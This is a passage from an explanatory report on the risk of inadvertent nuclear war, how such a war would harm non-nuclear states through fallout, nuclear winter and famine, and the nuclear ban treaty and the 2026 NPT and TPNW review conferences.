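A war needs at least two sides, so the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states may matter more than the number of states. Nine states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). A tenth would increase the number of states by 11 per cent but the number of pairs by 25 per cent, to 45.

But few of these pairs are hostile. Britain and France are allies, and Israel has no serious dispute with India. By a rough count, seven pairs could plausibly go to war: Russia with the United States, Britain or France; the United States with China or North Korea; and India with Pakistan or China. The effect of a tenth holder would depend on which state it was. A nuclear-armed Iran would add at least two hostile pairs, with Israel and the United States, but a nuclear-armed Brazil would probably add none. Counting pairs also leaves out wars between a nuclear-armed state and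 a state without nuclear weapons.

Even among hostile pairs of countries, the danger of a false alarm depends on how quickly the forces can fire. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent. The second result largely follows from the model's assumption that forces off alert never respond to a false alarm.

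The quality of warning systems also affects the risk, though less simply. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller ones. Around the start of 2026, orbital data showed movements that suggested several of Russia's newest warning satellites had failed, although some observers thought the movements were a planned change of orbit. Without working satellites, Russian officers would find it harder to dismiss a false radar alarm. However, Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does, and failed satellites cannot raise false alarms themselves.

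The fault-tree model does not include the number of civilian reactors, so doubling that number would not change the estimated risk of a mistaken launch if nothing else changed. This is reasonable for the direct causes, since a reactor in Canada or Bangladesh cannot affect what an American satellite detects or how long a president has to decide.

But the model takes the number of nuclear-armed states and the frequency of crises as given, and civilian programmes can affect both. An enrichment plant could help create a tenth nuclear-armed state, and the dispute over Iran's enrichment has already contributed to two wars. Terrorists could also make a bomb from civilian fissile material, and a government might mistake its explosion for an attack by another state. Barrett and colleagues included nuclear terrorism and found that it caused serious false warnings much less often than ordinary errors,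 at a median rate of 0.0006 a year compared with 0.01. Civilian use therefore affects the risk mainly through a few sensitive plants and materials, and its total effect could be larger than in the model if those plants lead to new nuclear-armed states.

### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

A range from 0.02 to 7 per cent is arguably too wide to count as an estimate. The inputs are partly guesses, there has never been an inadvertent nuclear war to test the model against, and the decimal places may make the figures seem more reliable than they are. Governments seem to have made little use of such methods. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to have a consistent way to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

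The usual reply is that leaders have to judge probabilities anyway, and can only choose whether to do so openly. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy's more hawkish advisers favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep that risk as low as possible. Both groups relied on estimates of the chance of nuclear war. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that the intuitive methods now common in arms control can produce highly variable results. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that a formal analysis can reveal routes to war that people might otherwise miss.

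The reply is strongest when analysts use a model to compare policies. Moving both countries' submarines away from each other's coasts cut the median risk by at least two thirds, whether or not the model allowed for mistaken launches in calm periods. A government that trusted how the model treats decision time could act on that result without knowing the true yearly risk.

The reply is weaker when someone needs to know the size of the risk, for example to decide how much to spend on reducing it. A constant yearly chance of 0.1 per cent gives about a 5 per cent chance over the next 50 years, while 1 per cent a year gives 39 per cent. The evidence cannot show which yearly figure is closer to the truth. Even 0.1 per cent a year is a thousand times the one-in-a-million yearly limit that American officials once set for an accidental detonation.

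## How a nuclear war would harm states that have no weapons

More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. A war between nuclear-armed states could still kill people in many of them, through radioactive fallout, smoke that cools the climate, failed harvests and the collapse of trade. Fallout is the best documented of these dangers because nuclear tests have already spread it. Smoke could kill far more people, but scientists disagree about how much of it would rise high enough to affect the climate.

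### Fallout and the evidence from nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion produces radioactive atoms, mostly fragments of split nuclei. After an explosion high in the air, as at Hiroshima, most of these atoms stay aloft as fine particles and spread thinly around the world. An explosion near the ground also sucks up soil and rubble, and radioactive particles fall downwind, mostly within a day. This local fallout is far more dangerous, and the wind can carry it across borders. An attack on the American missile silos in Montana and North Dakota, for instance, could contaminate parts of Canada.

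Radiation from fallout weakens quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People who stay in a good shelter for those two days avoid much of the dose.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The largest, Castle Bravo, exploded on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout reached the people of Rongelap, roughly 150 kilometres away, and American forces evacuated them about two days later. By then they had received between 1.5 and 2 sieverts of radiation, several hundred times the dose a person normally gets from natural sources in a year.

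In 2010, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands would eventually cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, on top of about 10,600 that would have occurred anyway. Among the 82 people on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll, they attributed about half of all cancers to fallout.

The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, more than 100 of them above ground. A 2005 study of about 19,500 villagers estimated doses from 0.02 to about 4 sieverts and found higher cancer death rates at higher doses. The estimated effect of dose roughly halved when the researchers left out the comparison villages, so differences between the villages other than radiation may explain part of it.

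Britain exploded 12 nuclear weapons in Australia between 1952 and 1957. Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman, says in Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) that the 1953 tests blinded her father, Yami. An Australian royal commission accepted in 1985 that a radioactive "black mist" had reached Aboriginal people after one of those tests and might have made some of them temporarily ill. It lacked the evidence to say whether the mist caused other injuries. Exposures are better documented for the roughly 11,000 Australians who worked at the tests. A 2006 government study found that most received less than a thousandth of a sievert. The workers' cancer rate was 23 per cent above the general population's, but it did not rise with the estimated dose.

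The medical campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026) attributes around a million excess cancer deaths worldwide to more than 2,000 nuclear tests. No health survey could detect that many deaths spread across the world and over many decades. Such global totals depend on the assumption that very small doses cause cancer in proportion to larger ones.

### Attacks on reactors and spent-fuel stores

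The fuel in a power reactor contains much more long-lived radioactive material than a nuclear bomb produces, although a reactor cannot explode like a bomb. By a rough calculation, the core of a large reactor holds as much caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, as 40 megatons of fission explosions would create. A store of used fuel can hold several times as much. The physicists Steve Fetter and Kosta Tsipis calculated in 1981 that a warhead exploding on a reactor would leave a much larger area contaminated for years than the same warhead would alone.

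An attacker could also cause a radioactive release without a nuclear weapon, by cutting off the water that cools the fuel. In 2017 Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel estimated that a fire in one densely packed American fuel pool could force about eight million people to relocate. They were studying accidents and terrorism, and a fire would do less harm at a pool with less fuel or fewer people nearby.

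Armies already fight around such sites. Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station, the largest in Europe, in 2022. By September 2026, when UN member states met to discuss disarmament, strikes had hit nuclear infrastructure in both Ukraine and Iran, according to Global Issues' *Weighing nuclear risks amid rising tensions and war* (2026).

Each new nuclear power station adds to the harm a war could do, because it is another possible target. But the contamination from an attack on one would be worst within a few hundred kilometres, and reactors have almost no effect on the climate danger, which comes from burning cities.

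### From burning cities to a colder climate

In the early 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cause freezing temperatures in summer, an effect they called nuclear winter. A warhead's flash ignites flammable material kilometres away, and its blast starts more fires, for example by breaking gas pipes. If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides.

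*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the usual conditions for a firestorm: light winds, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground, and half the buildings burning at once across at least 1.3 square kilometres. In the Second World War, firestorms formed in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden but not in Nagasaki, probably because of its uneven terrain.

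The height of the soot determines how long it lasts. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot that stops a little below the stratosphere may still reach it, because the dark particles absorb sunlight and heat the air around them, which rises and carries them up. Winds spread the soot around the world, and it blocks part of the sunlight. The land cools within weeks, less rain falls, and frosts shorten the growing season.

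In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They assumed the fires would send 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. In their model, more than a third of the soot that reached the stratosphere was still there after eight years, and growing seasons in the world's farming regions were up to 40 days shorter in the second to fifth years.

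The hot soot would also destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even this regional war would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

A war between the United States and Russia could produce 30 times as much soot. Joshua Coupe, who modelled such a war, told the science magazine Eos that temperatures would fall to almost 10°C below average after two or three years. Sunlight at the surface would drop by about 75 per cent and rainfall by about 58 per cent.

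### Whether the soot would rise high enough

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, studied the same India-Pakistan war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* and found no nuclear winter. They simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the great majority stayed below 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed most of it. The cooling was small and lasted no more than five years.

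The two groups disagree about how cities would burn, but they largely agree about how soot affects the climate. They used the same climate model, and when the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes of soot where Mills and colleagues had, the climate results were similar.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and two colleagues criticised the Los Alamos simulation in a 2019 publication. Their main objection was that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta with less than 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. This is too little for a firestorm, and less than a tenth of what Robock's group had estimated for Indian and Pakistani cities. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, although wartime firestorms burned for hours. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a smoke cloud, which can push the smoke higher.

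Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, reran the model with more fuel. Raising the fuel from 1 gram to 4 roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fires ran short of oxygen. They conceded that they had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that burns poorly. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is released early. They agreed that condensation needed more research, because it can cause a smoke cloud to rain out its soot.

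*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, partly supports each side. It found no global effect if 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre. If 16 grams burned in 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and affected the climate for about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier studies. Robock's colleagues estimated that the 50 most likely Indian and Pakistani targets hold 12.6 to 94.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre. If that estimate is right and most of the fuel would burn, the Livermore model suggests serious cooling, but for a shorter time than the earlier studies found.

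Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 heated up in the sun, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This supports one step in the argument, but those fires put no more than about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and they provide little evidence about how a modern concrete city would burn.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that the disagreement follows institutional interests, since the weapons laboratories benefit from policies that a nuclear winter would undermine. The Livermore result does not fit this pattern very well. The severe findings also have weaknesses. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) notes that a small number of researchers produced most of them, and that many rely on the same modelling data. But outsiders cannot easily check the Los Alamos calculations,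 because the data and code are hard to obtain.

The Los Alamos study is also weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, because it covers 100 small bombs. That war could involve thousands of larger ones, and bigger fires tend to send smoke higher.

### How many people might starve

In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war. They began with soot already in the stratosphere, so their results do not settle the argument about how much soot fires would put there. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war in which Russia fights the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well.

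| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

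Xia and colleagues used a climate model to predict temperature, rain and sunlight, and from these they estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that other crops would decline by the same proportion, and they modelled ocean fishing separately. In the smallest simulated war, calories from the four main crops fell by 7 per cent over the first five years. In the largest, those calories fell by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

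To estimate deaths from harvests, they assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that international food trade would stop, and that half the grain now fed to animals would go to people. They also assumed that each country would give 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. The last column shows how many people would get nothing, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

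Distance from the war would offer little protection. In the 27-million-tonne case, food production fell by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan, excluding direct war damage, but by 30 to 86 per cent in nuclear-armed states further north, such as Russia and China. Countries without weapons at similar latitudes would suffer the same cold. Australia and New Zealand would do much better, though they might receive many refugees.

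The estimate of more than two billion deaths requires at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. India and Pakistan had about 360 warheads between them in January 2026, and neither has claimed a test larger than about 45 kilotons. The second row, with 926 million people lacking food, is probably closer to what their present arsenals could do. Even that row assumes they would fire more than two thirds of their warheads at cities. The largest scenario uses more weapons than the nine nuclear-armed states together have deployed, although many American and Russian warheads are more powerful than 100 kilotons.

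The assumption about trade matters just as much. Stopping all food trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left about 5 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 350 million people, without enough food. In the 5-million-tonne case, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it evenly. Even in the 47-million-tonne case, there would be enough if people also ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing. Such cooperation seems unlikely after a nuclear war, but many of these deaths would still depend on what surviving governments did. In the largest war, sharing could not make up for the lost harvests.

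### Trade in food, fuel and medicine

A country could lose its imports even if the soot never reached the stratosphere. The war could destroy ports, factories and refineries, and governments elsewhere might ban exports to protect their own people. Several governments banned rice exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, which was a far smaller shock.

A collapse in trade would hurt farms as well as shops. Jehn cites research suggesting that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent, and part of this loss would be in addition to the losses from cold. Tractors and lorries need fuel, which many countries import. A study of New Zealand, one of the places best able to feed itself, found that it could lose access to medicines if trade collapsed. Xia and colleagues did not include shortages of fuel or fertiliser, so in this respect their estimates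 may be too low.

The estimates also leave out most ways of adapting, so they may be too high. Farmers could move hardier crops to warmer regions or grow seaweed, and factories could make protein with bacteria. According to Jehn's summary, Rivers and colleagues (2024) concluded that rapid adaptation and continued trade could prevent many, and perhaps all, famine deaths. Jehn, who wrote with help from an organisation that develops such foods, accepts that nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war.

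### The National Academies report and the UN panel

The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review covers each step from the explosions to social collapse, but leaves out fallout, which was outside the committee's remit. The committee did no modelling of its own. The agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories paid for the study.

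The National Academies committee did not choose between the rival estimates. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. These uncertainties add up, so nobody can say precisely what a given war would do. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios on different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It proposed scenarios with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and one with a single explosion, all smaller than the wars in many earlier studies.

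The United Nations is preparing a wider assessment, its first since 1988. The General Assembly created an independent panel of 21 scientists in December 2024, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel will cover fallout and the effects on climate, farming, health and the economy.

The panel includes people with very different views. Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who co-wrote the 2019 reply to Robock, is a member (New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said at the first meeting in September 2025 that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race (Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy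 chair* (2025)). Even the most severe estimate by Xia and colleagues leaves more than a billion people with food.

The panel consulted governments and campaign groups in New York in April 2026 and was still working in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

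## The treaty by which non-nuclear states ban nuclear weapons

Countries without nuclear weapons could suffer badly in a nuclear war, but they have no vote on how many weapons exist or when a government may use them. Their main legal protection is Article VI of the NPT, in which all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and nobody can enforce it. Some of these countries are trying to ban the weapons without waiting for the governments that own them, through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021.

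### The 1996 court opinion and the Marshall Islands cases

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion in July 1996, the court found no complete ban on the weapons in existing law. It also held that using them would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide whether this was still true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this second finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven dissenters thought the court should have called every use unlawful.

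The judges agreed unanimously that governments have a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as begin them. This is a stricter reading of Article VI than the nuclear-armed states usually give, but it still sets no deadline.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases in the same court accusing all nine nuclear-armed states of breaching this duty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to take part. In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the governments had breached the duty. It reasoned that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's earlier statements had been too general for each government to know it was being accused. The votes were nine to seven in the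 Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British one, where the president again had the casting vote. A separate case against the United States in American courts failed in 2017.

Since the court's objection was technical, the Marshall Islands could in principle have sent Britain a clear complaint and sued again. But in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction in cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept it too. A nuclear-armed state can in effect choose whether the court may judge it, so lawsuits offer other countries little.

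### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Groups of neighbouring countries have had more success in keeping nuclear weapons out of their regions. More than 100 countries belong to one of five nuclear-weapon-free zones. Members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to let anyone else station them on their territory. Each zone's treaty has a protocol in which the five nuclear-weapon states can promise not to use nuclear weapons against members.

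| Zone | Treaty opened for signature | Nuclear-weapon states that have ratified the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | All five |
| South Pacific | 1985 | All except the United States |
| South-East Asia | 1995 | None by mid-2025 |
| Africa | 1996 | All except the United States |
| Central Asia | 2006 | All except the United States |

Several of these ratifications have conditions. Britain, for example, reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if a zone member attacks it in alliance with a nuclear-armed state. The zones do prevent other governments from basing weapons across most of the southern hemisphere, which could otherwise make the region a target. They cannot protect the region from fallout or a colder climate after a nuclear war elsewhere, and they do not limit the size of anyone's arsenal.

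### From the humanitarian conferences to the 2017 vote

Non-nuclear states once had a stronger bargaining position inside the NPT. The treaty first ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, calls the 1995 conference that made this decision a watershed. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so non-nuclear states could no longer make its survival depend on progress on disarmament. At the next review, in 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date.

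By 2010 many governments had lost patience, and some began to discuss nuclear weapons mainly in terms of what an explosion would do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria each held a conference on this in 2013 or 2014. Attendance rose from about 130 countries at the first to 158 at the third. The Red Cross told delegates that no government or aid organisation could adequately help survivors in a bombed city. Austria then drafted a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 countries endorsed it.

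Supporters of a ban had precedents in the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which governments had negotiated without the largest military powers. The UN's permanent disarmament conference in Geneva works by consensus, so those powers could have blocked a ban there, and it had produced no treaty since 1996. Supporters therefore went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

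A General Assembly committee voted to begin negotiations in October 2016. Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour, a month after its fifth nuclear test. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands voted against. The Netherlands has American nuclear bombs on its territory and was the only NATO member to attend. The fiftieth ratification came in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

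### What the treaty prohibits and how a nuclear-armed state could join

Parties to the TPNW promise never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another state station the weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do anything the treaty forbids. The last two rules go further than the NPT, under which Germany and Italy can host American bombs. The treaty does not restrict civilian nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, and its preamble affirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

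A nuclear-armed state could join in two ways. It could destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors confirm this, much as South Africa did when it joined the NPT in 1991. Or it could join while still armed, take its weapons off operational status at once, and destroy them under a legally binding plan. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year deadline for destroying the weapons, which can be extended by up to five years. A country that hosts another state's weapons would have 90 days to get them removed.

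The treaty requires its parties to designate a "competent international authority" to negotiate and verify the elimination of a weapons programme (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). In September 2026, the parties were still discussing which body and what methods to use, according to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) in a newsletter about the coming Review Conference.

### Duties to victims and contaminated land

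Article 6 requires each party to help people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, and to take steps towards cleaning up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other parties to assist if they can, and gives a special responsibility to any party that has used or tested the weapons, but no state that has done so has joined. The Article 6 duties therefore fall on countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States carried out tests, and not on the governments responsible. Supporters chose this arrangement partly because an affected government can reach its own people, and because the testing states might never pay.

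Unlike the prohibitions, these articles need money and institutions. *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, urged the parties to prioritize the articles and warned against continuing to rely on feasibility studies and open-ended discussion.

### Who has joined

The TPNW had 75 parties in December 2026, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to a UN News report republished as allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries and include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh, New Zealand and South Africa. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed, nor has any NATO member. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection, are outside the treaty too.

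The treaty gained 23 parties between October 2020 and September 2024, but only two more in the following two years. Most countries that could join without upsetting a nuclear-armed ally may already have done so.

### The first Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty's first five years. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, but 46 other countries outside the treaty attended as observers (Associated Press report in Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)). The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)).

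In their most practical decision, the parties created a UN-run programme to help people harmed by nuclear weapons. It will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer money or other aid. The parties did not agree on an international trust fund, though they promised to keep working towards one. Without a fund, communities depend on voluntary offers, so the programme could provide useful help or almost none.

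The joint declaration from the treaty's first review conference rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). It also called on nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks.

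### The case against the treaty

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years, and that a ban that ignored this would not eliminate a single weapon. The treaty has not eliminated any so far.

Allies make a similar argument. At the 2026 NPT conference, the German government said that Germany must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the EU, according to documentation by IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear arms. Germany had sent observers to the TPNW meetings of 2022 and 2023 but not to the 2025 meeting. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, few European governments wanted to weaken a promise of nuclear protection. American protection may also have kept Germany, Japan and South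 Korea from building their own nuclear weapons, so a ban that only ended such protection could lead to more arsenals.

Critics add that verification is weak. The treaty requires its members to keep the IAEA safeguards they already have, or to accept the standard NPT safeguards agreement if they have none. It does not require the Additional Protocol, which inspectors need in order to look for undeclared sites. Supporters answer that the NPT doesn't require it either. That is a fair reply for countries that have never had nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state would be very unlikely to disarm without much better assurance that its rivals were not hiding a few warheads.

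Public pressure might also disarm only the more open societies, because campaigners can lobby parliaments and pension funds far more easily in Britain or France than in Russia, China or North Korea.

The claim that deterrence keeps the peace is harder to assess. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason. But nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces in 1973 or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982. The record since 1945 is also too short to show that the yearly risk of nuclear war is low. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the Review Conference, told delegates that the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used, deliberately or by accident, "defies credibility".

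Even if deterrence works, some people bear its risks without getting its benefits. A German may reasonably accept some risk of nuclear war in return for protection against Russia, but someone in Kiribati or Nigeria shares the risk without being offered the protection. The treaty's opponents answer this complaint less well than any other its supporters make.

### Whether the ban has changed anyone's behaviour

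Supporters expect the treaty to influence even states that never join. They argue that a ban makes the weapons shameful, discourages banks from financing them and gradually changes the law.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear-armed states take the stigma seriously. In October 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations, warning that a ban could make nuclear cooperation with them harder. Four years later it asked countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, in a letter to them. Governments do not usually make this much effort to oppose a treaty they think is meaningless. In November 2022 the G20, which includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", some months after the TPNW's parties had condemned all nuclear threats. But Russia signed that declaration, and in 2024 it broadened the circumstances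 in which it says it might use nuclear weapons.

The landmine treaty was the best precedent for a ban working through stigma, because the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines without joining it. The precedent looks weaker now, because in 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. These decisions suggest that stigma restrains governments best when they feel safe.

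The number of financial institutions investing in companies that make nuclear weapons fell from 287 in early 2024 to 260 a year later, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and the Dutch group PAX. Over the same period, the value of the shares and bonds that investors held in these companies rose from 477 billion dollars to 514 billion, so the companies were not short of capital. In any case, governments pay for the weapons, and ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states increased their spending from 72.6 billion dollars in 2020 to about 100 billion in 2024.

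The TPNW binds only the states that join it. It could help create customary law, which binds states generally, but governments that object consistently from the start can usually exempt themselves, and the nuclear-armed states have been careful to object. The TPNW is harder to leave than the NPT. A party must give 12 months' notice rather than three, and cannot complete its withdrawal while it is fighting a war. But the countries most likely to seek a bomb have not accepted these terms. Iran and Saudi Arabia both voted for the treaty in 2017, and neither had signed it by 2025.

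Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, pointed to two recent changes in how nuclear-armed states treat victims. Britain opened an inquiry concerning the veterans of its nuclear tests shortly before the Review Conference, and French legislators voted during the conference to widen compensation for victims of French tests. The timing makes it plausible that the TPNW had some influence, but both changes might have happened without it. France passed its first compensation law in 2010, seven years before the treaty, and British veterans had campaigned for decades.

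The treaty has not restrained the nuclear-armed states' arsenals. Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal within two months of the treaty's entry into force, China has added warheads, and New START has expired. Even sympathetic groups accept this. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the Review Conference published by the Arms Control Association, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against testing and nuclear threats, but said it had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear-armed states. The treaty didn't cause their rearmament, which owes much more to war and rivalry.

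### The failed NPT Review Conference of 2026

The NPT review conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, shows how much harder agreement is when nuclear-armed states take part. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final document forward because he judged that there was no consensus on it. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

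This time an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept the sentence, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities had been removed.

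The document had already lost most of what non-nuclear states wanted. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft called disarmament urgent, criticised the expansion of arsenals and supported a successor to New START. It also affirmed that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Negotiators had removed or weakened all of this by the fourth version. They also dropped a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, a request that the TPNW's parties adopted in December. The United States said it could have accepted the fourth version. InDepthNews quotes its closing statement as adding that the NPT is called the non-proliferation treaty, "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

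The failure has no immediate legal effect, since all the NPT's obligations remain in force. British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* lists some positive signs, including a joint statement on disarmament education backed by 116 parties. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep honouring their side of the bargain regardless. The parties will not hold another review until 2031.

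The TPNW's members reached consensus easily because they already agreed and the states with the most to lose were absent. The NPT's 191 parties include five states with nuclear weapons and many of their allies, and any party can block consensus. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the two conferences that the TPNW works and that the NPT doesn't.

### How much leverage the other states have gained

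States without nuclear weapons have gained considerable influence over how governments discuss the weapons, a little over how governments treat victims, and almost none over the arsenals. The TPNW gives them a permanent forum that none of the nine nuclear-armed states can block, but it has not changed what any of the nine can do with their weapons.

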